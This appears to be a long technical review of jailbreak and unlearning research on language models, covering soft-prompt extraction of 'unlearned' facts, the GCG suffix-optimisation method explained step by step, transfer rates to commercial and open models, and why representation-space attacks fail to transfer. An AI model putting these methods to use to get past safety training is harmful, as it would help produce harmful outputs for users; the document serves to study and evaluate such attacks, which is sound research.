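Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example after a privacy complaint. Asking the model about the information is a weak test of whether it is gone, because the model may have learned only to avoid the subject. Schwinn and colleagues therefore used soft prompts to test for it.

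They mainly tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 simple questions with GPT-4's help and gave the optimiser only an affirmative opening as its target, with no hint of the answer. For the question about Harry's godfather, the target could begin an answer but not contain "Sirius Black". They then searched the model's outputs for the correct keyword.

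| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, individual soft prompts | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, one universal soft prompt | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples and no soft prompt | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompts and random sampling together | 38.2% |

The figures for soft prompts alone include answers that the researchers read out of the model's intermediate layers. For the normal output alone, the earlier version gives 20.0% for individual soft prompts and 25.5% for the universal one. Two existing methods that extract unlearned facts from the layers without soft prompts scored 7.2% and 9.0%.

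The universal soft prompt appears to recover nearly everything the original model knew, but it was scored more leniently. The original model had one attempt per question, while the attack counted as successful if the keyword appeared in any output collected during optimisation. Random sampling, with 100 attempts and no access to gradients, did almost as well. Soft-prompt attempts that triggered the target opening contained the answer 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for random sampling. Both methods show that much of the supposedly deleted information was still in the model and that someone could get it by asking repeatedly.

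The universal attack's success rate fell from 30.9% with one or five vectors to 25.5% with twenty. Schwinn and colleagues think a larger prompt can satisfy the target in ways unrelated to the answer. They also optimised a single vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. It recovered 28.6% of the answers there, so it must have done something more general than store the answers to particular questions.

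TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, allows more control. No model could have learned these facts from text written before the benchmark appeared, so the researchers taught them to Llama 2 and then made it unlearn 1% of them, using two methods. They scored answers by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Soft prompts with the target "Sure, the answer is" raised the score from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53 for one unlearning method, and from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.54 for the other. These are large gains, but an answer that gets an author's birthplace wrong can still match most of the words in the reference answer.

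Schwinn and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether soft prompts could draw out text from pre-training. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimised a universal soft prompt on 527 of them, so that Llama 3 8B would predict the second sentence from the first. On 100 new pairs, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The prompt may have drawn out memorised text, but the score would also rise if the prompt only made the model imitate the book's style and reuse its characters' names.

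### When the soft prompt supplies the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise a harder objection in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They asked how many added vectors it takes to make a model produce a given sentence. If unlearning works, the unlearned model should need more vectors than a model that still has the information.

Soft prompts could make Llama 2 output the TOFU facts, which are about invented authors, even when the model had never learned them. The attack needed an average of 2.95 vectors for a model that had learned the facts, 3.07 for one that had never seen them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for versions that had gone through one of seven unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for Llama 3 were similar.

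Chen and colleagues then used meaningless strings of random characters. A single vector could make a model produce a string of 150 characters, and ten vectors could make it produce more than 400. One vector has ample room to encode 150 characters for the model to decode. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them carry about 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits, while one input vector in these models has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each.

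The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Chen and colleagues optimised towards the whole answer, while Schwinn and colleagues optimised only towards its opening. Gradient descent can write a full target answer into the vectors, so getting that answer as output doesn't show whether the model knew it. If the target leaves the answer out, optimisation has no direct way to put it into the vectors, so an output such as "Sirius Black" must come from the model unless it is a lucky guess.

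However, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, especially over many attempts. Running the same attack on a model that never had the information controls for this. Schwinn and colleagues report no such control for TOFU, although they could have used the original Llama 2. Their results are still good evidence that unlearning hid information it should have removed, but they don't show exactly how much.

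The same problem weakens the claim that a soft prompt reveals only what a model can already do. Freezing the weights prevents the model from learning, but the prompt can still add outside information. This risk is smaller in jailbreak tests if the target is a short opening with none of the harmful details.

### Counting vectors as a measure of distance

Nordby turns the number of vectors into a measurement. The idea is that a behaviour close to what a model does anyway should need only a short soft prompt, while a remote one should need a long prompt or remain out of reach. Let L(n) be the model's loss on a task after optimising a soft prompt of n vectors. The conditional distance is then

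C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

where T is the loss that counts as good enough. Many tasks have no natural threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for the point of saturation, where another vector reduces the loss by no more than some small amount.

The main experiments used small models from the Pythia family. Nordby optimised each soft prompt on a large set of examples and measured the loss on new ones. These are the losses for the model with 410 million parameters:

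| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Find a path across a small board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |

With T = 1, the shortest tested prompt that succeeds has 1 vector for repeating one token, 4 for pathfinding and 16 for repeating nine tokens. Predicting eight places ahead fails at every tested length. Adding vectors after the first improves it very little, so a longer prompt probably wouldn't help much.

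A soft prompt can lower a model's loss on a task without making the model good at it. In chess, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's loss on recorded games fell from 2.40 with no vectors to 1.01 with 64 and 0.91 with 1,024. Yet even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that these models had little hidden skill at chess and that the vectors mainly improved superficial features such as move format.

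The number of vectors needed also depends on how well the optimiser works. In the pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because Nordby had to stop training early for lack of computing power. When Chen and colleagues allowed more optimisation steps, every sentence in their two benchmarks needed only one or two vectors. The number of vectors is therefore comparable between models only if optimisation is sufficient and equally thorough on each. However, Nordby's use of new examples protects against the worst problem in the unlearning tests, since a soft prompt can't score well on thousands of unseen texts by storing their contents.

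In the experiment closest to jailbreaking, Nordby tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Nordby optimised soft prompts to make the original model and the chat version better at predicting ordinary web text. Without soft prompts, the chat version's loss was 0.0245 higher (2.3342 against 2.3097). With a 64-vector soft prompt for each model, the gap shrank by nearly two-thirds, to 0.0087 (2.2935 against 2.2848). The soft prompts did this without changing the models' weights, and they hadn't been optimised to produce bad behaviour.

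The chat model still tended to write dialogue, but the assistant in that dialogue was much more willing to follow a system message that called for cruel or obscene replies, at least in the sample outputs. Nordby didn't measure an attack success rate, and average loss on web text is a very indirect measure of safety. The result still fits the evidence that chat training often leaves the earlier model largely intact.

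## Suffixes found on open models: the 2023 claim and a test on 13 models

An attacker who can only send a model text cannot use a soft prompt, so the danger to closed models depends on whether hard prompts transfer. The best-known evidence of transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers optimised suffixes on small open models, tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial systems, and reported success on up to 87% of harmful requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested the same method on 13 open models and found that its suffixes transferred to some models but almost never to others.

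### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient chooses tokens

Zou and colleagues leave the request unchanged and optimise a suffix that follows it. The target text is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for peanut soup". Without the repetition, the optimiser could succeed with a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke", because the model would say "Sure" and then tell one.

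Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works with real tokens throughout, so it has no vectors to round. It uses the gradient only to decide which token swaps are worth trying. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current suffix and use it to estimate the loss after every possible swap of a single token.
2. For each position in the suffix, shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimates.
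3. Pick a random sample of swaps from the shortlists and run the model on each one to find its true loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest true loss.

The estimate for replacing one token with another is

estimated loss = current loss + ∇L · (new embedding − old embedding)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the old token's embedding. A single gradient computation gives estimates for all of the roughly one million possible swaps in a 20-token suffix.

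The estimates can be badly wrong, because they assume that the slope stays the same from the old token to the new one, but step 3 catches such mistakes. In the four-token vocabulary used earlier to explain PEZ, replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) gives an estimated loss of 3.28 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.48, which looks like an improvement on 3.28, but the true loss is 6.48.

GCG differs only slightly from an older method, AutoPrompt. Both check candidate swaps by running the model, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model runs per round. They first tested whether each method could make a model output an exact harmful sentence. They then optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

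| Task and model | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence, Vicuna 7B | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact sentence, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| New requests, Vicuna 7B | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| New requests, Llama 2 7B Chat | 1% | 35% | 84% |

AutoPrompt was as good as GCG at getting Vicuna to answer new requests, so GCG's advantage shows mainly on harder tasks. PEZ, which had improved film-review classification, almost never worked on either chat model.

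These results show cross-prompt transfer on the source model. To encourage cross-model transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on several models at once, adding their losses and gradients. This is straightforward when the models share a tokenizer, because each model supplies one estimate for each vocabulary entry, regardless of how its embeddings are arranged. Gradients with respect to the embeddings themselves can't simply be added across models.

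### The transfer rates for closed models

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third using those models together with the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long suffix. They tested all four suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests, so a suffix succeeded only if it transferred to both a new model and a new request.

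| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
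| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The headline figures come from the last row, where each request gets up to four attempts. Elsewhere the paper reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the difference. Pooling the attempts raises the success rate most for PaLM 2, where no single suffix exceeded 36.1%.

Zou and colleagues also gave each suffix more attempts on PaLM 2. They used deterministic settings for the ChatGPT and Claude models, but sampled eight responses per request from PaLM 2 and counted the request as a success if any of them was harmful. The 36.1% for one suffix is therefore the rate at which at least one of eight responses was harmful. The average chance that a single response is harmful must lie between about 5.5%, if every request is equally difficult (1 − (1 − 0.055)⁸ ≈ 0.36), and 36%, if some requests always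 work and the rest never do.

Even without pooling, one suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, on requests not used in the optimisation. On Claude 2, the attack succeeded for only about eight of the 388 requests, even after all four attempts. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model. Their published example of a harmful answer from Claude 2 also required an extra step written by hand, so it isn't evidence that a suffix alone works on that model.

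Combining the suffixes into one long suffix worked much better than any short one on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification.

Further optimisation could also reduce transfer. As Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on the four open models, its success on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then started to fall, although the loss on the open models didn't get worse. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to the open models. A low loss on those models therefore doesn't reliably predict which suffix will transfer best.

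Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, was more cautious in a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, than the paper's title might suggest. He said that his GPT-3.5 demonstration worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder. Of pasting suffixes into closed models, he said "it works. Sometimes." He also said that the researchers didn't know why.

### The test on 13 open models

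Closed models are difficult to test because their developers can add filters or patch a known attack without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues therefore focused on open models, which they grouped by type of training.

| Training | Models |
|---|---|
| Preference optimisation for safety | Gemma 2B and 7B; Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B; Starling 7B alpha and beta |
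| Fine-tuning without preference optimisation for safety | Vicuna 7B and 13B; Guanaco 7B and 13B; Koala 7B; MPT 7B Chat; OpenChat 3.5 7B |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which may include refusals. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour the kind of answer that a person or another model preferred in comparisons.

Meade and colleagues measured how much a suffix adds to the success rate:

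ΔASR = attack success rate with the suffix − attack success rate without it

If a model answers 30% of harmful requests without the suffix and 45% with it, ΔASR is 15 points. They replaced negative values with zero, which can only make an attack look better. Their judge was Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as harmful or harmless. Its labels agreed fairly well with human judgments on 256 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Llama Guard doesn't check whether a harmful response answers the request.

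The test on 13 models used the same 25 requests that were used to find the suffixes. This makes it easier than the 2023 test, since a suffix has to transfer to a new model but not to new requests. The figures are also coarse, because with only 25 requests, each one changes the result by four percentage points.

Meade and colleagues began with the source models that Zou and colleagues had recommended: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. They found three suffixes for each combination and averaged the results. The average ΔASR was close to zero for all six preference-optimised models. Results for the other models were mixed. MPT 7B was susceptible to suffixes from two of the three combinations, and suffixes from the Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B. But OpenChat resisted, so suffixes didn't always transfer to models without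 preference optimisation.

They saw similarly uneven transfer with AutoDAN and with BEAST, which builds its suffixes from tokens that the source model considers likely. This is weaker evidence, because neither attack worked as well for them as its inventors had reported, and a suffix may fail on a receiving model simply because it is poor. On Vicuna 7B, BEAST succeeded on 33.3% of the requests tried, compared with a published figure of 95%, and AutoDAN succeeded on 46.7%, compared with 97.7%.

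### Failures between the Llama 2 models

Preference-optimised models might share weaknesses that Vicuna lacks, so Meade and colleagues also used them as source models, individually and in pairs from the same family. None of the nine single models or pairs produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes failed to transfer in either direction between Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat, although the two models share a tokenizer.

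The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes barely worked on the 13B model, where their average ΔASR was 4 points. Two of the three produced no harmful answers there, so the third must have gained about 12 points, or three requests out of 25. When suffixes were optimised on both models together, two of three failed on both. Some apparent failures of transfer are therefore failures to find a working suffix, even though each search could run for up to 24 hours.

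The failure to transfer from the 7B model to the 13B model is more informative, because GCG can work well on the 7B model, where it had an 84% success rate in 2023. This suggests that belonging to the same family isn't enough for a suffix to transfer between models.

Models that resist transferred suffixes can still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues call the preference-optimised models "extremely robust" to transferred suffixes, but in tests by Schwinn and colleagues, soft prompts and a text attack with a hand-designed template each succeeded on every request to Llama 2 7B Chat.

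Suffixes transferred much more reliably between requests than between models. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on fine-tuned models with their 25 requests, then tried them on the same models with requests from five other sets, including some on controversial topics and some for hate speech. The suffixes generally worked on these too, though less well on one set. On all four models they discuss in detail, ΔASR was even higher for 25 new requests from the original benchmark than for the 25 used in optimisation.

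### Does the type of safety training explain the difference?

Meade and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could provide the same protection as preference optimisation. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The fine-tuned model refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as reliably as the chat model. But after 100 steps of a direct GCG attack, its ΔASR was at least 40 points, while that of the chat model was still zero.

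They also tried transferring suffixes from 21 sources to such models, and reported the best result for each receiving model. Koala was highly susceptible, as was Saferpaca, a model fine-tuned on general instructions with 2,000 safety instructions added. Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling beta showed almost no transfer even from the best source. This is strong evidence that they resist transfer, because choosing the best of so many sources favours the attack.

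However, the cleanest comparison doesn't support preference optimisation as the cause. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset, one with fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO). GCG broke both versions about equally fast and often. The researchers suggest that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. Alternatively, something other than preference optimisation may have protected the larger models. Several had gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can correct them.

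Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found the opposite pattern when they tested 12 attacks, including GCG, on 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. In most cases, models with only supervised fine-tuning were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts that had also gone through DPO. This need not contradict the results for Llama 2, because the effect of DPO seems to depend more on the preferences in its training data than on the method itself. A developer who uses DPO mainly to make answers more helpful may weaken refusals.

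Model size is another possible explanation. In their study, described earlier, of how judges affect GCG's success rate, Tan and colleagues directly attacked three models of very different sizes. They used harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
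| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | not usable | 4.0% |

Phrase matching was useless for GPT-OSS because the model reasons in writing before it answers and rarely uses the listed phrases. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate fell sharply as model size increased. But the three models come from different developers, so they differ in training as well as size. Tan and colleagues also kept their searches short to save computing power, and a short search may be too weak for a large model. For harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o judged 12.3% of attacks on GPT-OSS successful, three times the share for the general requests.

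Wang and colleagues found that vulnerability was related to training details but not to size. Their 59 models had at most 5 billion parameters, and the only two larger models they added for comparison had 12 and 14 billion, so their results can't rule out an advantage for a model with 20 billion. Even without an attack, 37.3% of the 59 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

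### How both papers can be right

The 2023 and 2025 papers measured transfer in different ways.

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving models | Open models, mostly without preference optimisation, and five closed ones | 13 open models, six with preference optimisation for safety |
| Test requests | 388 new ones | The 25 used to find the suffixes |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard |
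| Success without the suffix | Reported separately | Subtracted |
| Combining suffixes | Best suffix, or any success among four | Average of three |

The last row can make a large difference even with the same suffixes and models. Suppose three suffixes get the kitchen assistant to give peanut recipes for 60%, 10% and 5% of requests. The average is 25%, and the best suffix scores 60%. If a request counts whenever any suffix works, the rate is between 60% and 75%, depending on how much the successes overlap. An attacker who can try all three cares about this combined rate, but predicting how well another suffix will work requires the average.

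Meade and colleagues also set a demanding standard, calling transfer inconsistent when suffixes from a given source fail on most other models. Suffixes that broke five of the 12 other models would count as transferring inconsistently, but an attacker could still find them useful.

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment to find out whether their different conclusion came from their methods or their choice of models. They used the original judge and search length, took the best of three suffixes as in 2023, and tested on 388 new requests. The results for Vicuna 7B and 13B, Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B were similar to those of Zou and colleagues, but no suffix transferred to Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues concluded that their wider range of models explained the disagreement.

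This is convincing for Llama 2, which resisted even under the more generous scoring. Zou and colleagues listed Llama 2 7B Chat among their receiving models but, as Meade and colleagues point out, reported no transfer rate for it. The experiment is a limited replication of cross-model transfer, though, because the suffixes came from the Vicuna and Guanaco models. Of the four models that matched, only MPT was a receiving model.

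Search length may explain some of the other differences. In the main experiments of Meade and colleagues, searches averaged about 1,730 steps. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps in 2023 and had already seen transfer decline within that range. Some of the longer searches may have produced suffixes too specialised to transfer.

GPT-3.5 doesn't fit a simple division by type of training. Meade and colleagues class it as preference-optimised, but they also found that suffixes transferred to it when they judged responses by whether they contained refusal phrases. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so it may share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses, which could explain why suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5.

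### A study that relied on transfer

The belief that suffixes reliably transfer affected other research. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) studied whether different kinds of jailbreak change a model's hidden representations in similar ways. For their GCG example, they applied an existing universal suffix to Vicuna 13B, where it worked about 3% of the time.

Ball and Panickssery (2024) summarised their work in a forum post, *Jailbreak steering generalization*. A reader asked why their result was so far below the more than 95% reported in the original GCG paper. Ball and Panickssery replied that they had relied too much on the claim that suffixes transfer and hadn't optimised the suffix again for their model and requests. They then updated their paper and the post with newly optimised suffixes.

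The published version, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, gives both results for four models and 352 requests.

| Model | Reused suffix | Suffix optimised for the model and request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 3.1% | 85.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 23.9% | 58.8% |
| MPT 7B | 50.0% | 12.8% |

The new suffixes fit both the model and the individual request, so some of the gap on the first three models may come from fitting the request rather than from weak transfer between models. But in the first column, the same text worked 12 times as often on the smaller Vicuna model as on the larger one.

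MPT 7B reverses the pattern, with the reused suffix scoring 50% and the new ones 12.8%. The new search probably went badly on this model, and after reading the responses, Ball and colleagues considered even 12.8% too high. The 50% agrees with the 2023 and 2025 experiments, in which MPT 7B was also among the easiest models to jailbreak with suffixes found on other models. Ball and colleagues also tried the reused suffix on three models with stronger safety training. It scored 0.3% on Llama 2 13B, 0.6% on Llama 3 8B and 6.8% on Llama 3.2 3B, which agrees with the poor transfer to Llama 2 that Meade and colleagues found.

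### Reports on newer models

ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that prompts generated automatically with a small open model transferred to GPT-5 and succeeded on 53% of a set of harmful goals. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms developed on small open models also transferred to a much larger model trained to resist attacks, although they had to find new prompts for that model.

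## Why soft prompts fail on other models while text can succeed

Wen and colleagues ruled out moving soft prompts between models partly because each model arranges its embedding space differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) developed this reason into a general hypothesis about which attacks transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

A text suffix is a data-space attack, which changes the input that every model receives. A soft prompt is a representation-space attack, which changes the vectors inside one model. One hypothesis is that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks don't unless the two models arrange their vectors in nearly the same way. This hypothesis is supported by a proof about simplified networks and by experiments on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which accept pictures as well as text.

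### Two networks with the same outputs but different vectors

The proof starts with a network that turns an input x into a hidden representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers, and then into a single output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here w is a list of H weights, and the dot means the network multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The output could be the model's score for the word "thunder", which an attacker wants to raise.

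A second network holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing the H numbers that can be undone. Its weights are Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

This equals the first network's output for every possible input, so any change to the text has exactly the same effect on both.

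Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output rises by w · δ, but the second network's output rises by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The attack does equal harm only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ.

For example, suppose Q swaps the two numbers in a two-dimensional vector, and let w = (3, 1) and φ(x) = (2, 1). The first network's output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The second network has the representation (1, 2) and the weights (1, 3), so its output is also 7.

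| Change | Effect on first network | Effect on second network |
|---|---|---|
| New text that moves the first representation to (3, 1) | +3 | +3 |
| Add (1, 0) to the representation | +3 | +1 |
| Add (1, −1) to the representation | +2 | −2 |
| Add (1, 1) to the representation | +4 | +4 |

The new text moves the second network's representation to (1, 3), which gives the same output of 10. The added vectors are not guaranteed to produce the same output on both networks, and (1, −1) has the opposite effect on the second network.

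The last row shows a small error in the paper. Gupta and colleagues treat the condition for equal harm as equivalent to wᵀQ = wᵀ, but that equation has to hold only if every δ must harm both networks equally. In the example, wᵀQ is (1, 3) and wᵀ is (3, 1), yet adding (1, 1) affects both networks equally. A single δ does equal harm if it is at right angles to Qᵀw − w. This hardly helps an attacker, who optimises δ on the first network without knowing Q and would meet the condition only by luck.

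An attacker who knew Q could translate the attack by adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's representation, which raises that network's output by exactly w · δ. An attacker could therefore remove the obstacle described in the proof by working out how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's.

### How much of the effect survives a random rotation

To estimate the typical loss, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation or reflection, which changes the directions of vectors but not their lengths. If the attacker can add a vector of limited length, the best choice on the first network points in the direction of w. The transfer ratio is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

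R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and Qw. In the two-dimensional example, R = (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.6.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is usually close to zero. It is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way half the time. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)), and the chance that its size reaches some value t is at most 2 × exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). These are the results for the three widths of language model that Gupta and colleagues later tested:

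| Dimensions | Average size of R | Chance that its size reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.018 | below 8 in 100,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | below 3 in a billion |
| 5,120 | 0.011 | below 2 in 100 billion |

The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but only the chance of a large ratio falls that fast. The ratio's average size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

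The ratio also depends on the limit on the vector's length. In this linear network, an attacker could make up for a ratio of 0.012 by adding a vector about 80 times longer, if the sign happened to be right. Real soft prompts usually have no length limit, but real networks aren't linear, so a vector 80 times longer may not have 80 times the effect.

A larger limitation is that the proof assumes its conclusion about text, since two networks that give the same output for every text input must respond identically to a jailbreak. Real models agree on most ordinary text but can disagree on a string of optimised gibberish, as Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat did in tests by Meade and colleagues. The proof shows that text attacks can transfer between models with completely different vectors, but it doesn't establish which ones will. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ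 by more than a random rotation.

### The same attack on pixels and on hidden layers

In their cleanest experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The copies differed only in the random seed used for training, and all reached about 95% accuracy.

The researchers took 20 pictures from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the representation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and then tested it on others.

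Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks used to find them, or slightly less well. Changes to the hidden layers could succeed just as often on the source networks but mostly failed elsewhere. Attacks at layer 1 sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't diverged much that early. Allowing larger changes made the attacks stronger on the source networks, but neither that nor using more source networks improved transfer.

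This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the networks, pictures and goal stay the same and only the place of the change varies. However, Gupta and colleagues limited the change to each value to between 0.25 and 1, depending on the test, which weakens the evidence somewhat. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they often do, even a limit of 0.25 allows a faint picture of the chosen class to be painted over the original. Any competent classifier might respond to that picture, whereas a hidden layer has no equivalent that all ten networks would recognise.

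### Soft prompts moved between language models

Gupta and colleagues grouped eight language models by embedding length, because a soft prompt doesn't fit a model whose embeddings have a different length.

| Numbers per embedding | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| 4,096 | Llama 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3 8B |
| 5,120 | Llama 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Nemo Instruct |

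The researchers optimised a universal soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model, placed it before new harmful requests, and then gave the same vectors to the other models in the group. They repeated this five times for each source model, with different random seeds. GPT-4.1-mini rated how much each response helped with the harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the rating each model received without the attack.

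The soft prompts hardly ever raised the rating on a receiving model. They were also unreliable on the source models, where success varied greatly with the random seed. Gupta and colleagues say that this limits their conclusions, since a soft prompt that fails on its source model can't show much about transfer. But the soft prompts that worked on their source model also failed on the other models.

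The experiment has no text attack on the same eight models. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues, in which suffixes optimised on Vicuna supposedly raised the rating by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. That study didn't use this rating. It measured attack success rates, and the 24% seems to be an average of those. Subtracting the success rate of the unaltered request from that of the better Vicuna suffix gives these gains:

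| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | PaLM 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 points | 26.5 points | 2.6 points | 31.7 points | 23.3 points |

The average is close to the quoted figure but describes none of the four models well, least of all Claude 1. Including Claude 2, where the gain was zero, would reduce the average to 18.7 points.

The language-model experiment shows that soft prompts fail to transfer between these models, but it doesn't show that text would have done better. Text might also have failed on several of the eight, since suffixes rarely transferred to the preference-optimised models that Meade and colleagues tested. Running GCG on the same models, with the same requests and judge, would show whether text transfers better.

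### Image jailbreaks that work on only one model

Two failures to transfer image jailbreaks had prompted the hypothesis. An attacker can optimise an image much like a soft prompt, by adjusting its pixels until the model complies with the accompanying request. Researchers expected these images to transfer between vision-language models because pixel attacks transfer between image classifiers and text attacks sometimes transfer between language models.

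*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models built by combining different vision and language components. In such a model, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them, and a language model reads the results alongside the text embeddings.

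Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, even for new requests. None transferred to other VLMs, including those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised images on eight models at once. These images jailbroke all eight models but no others. Optimising on eight models took about as many steps as optimising on one, which suggests that adding models did little to narrow the search.

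Gupta and colleagues returned to the Prismatic collection to test text suffixes. They used GCG to optimise each suffix on a pair of VLMs and tested it on 14 others, without any image input. They did this for eight pairs, with three random seeds each. Success rates on receiving models reached 100% at best, but a single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and receiving models shared a language component, while the vision component made little or no difference.

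A VLM given no image works as an ordinary language model with some extra training, and several of these 16 VLMs were built from the same language models, so part of the transfer is between closely related models. Building a VLM can also undo some of its language model's safety training, which makes all of these models easier to jailbreak. But image jailbreaks had the same advantages in the earlier study and still failed to transfer, so neither point explains the difference between images and text.

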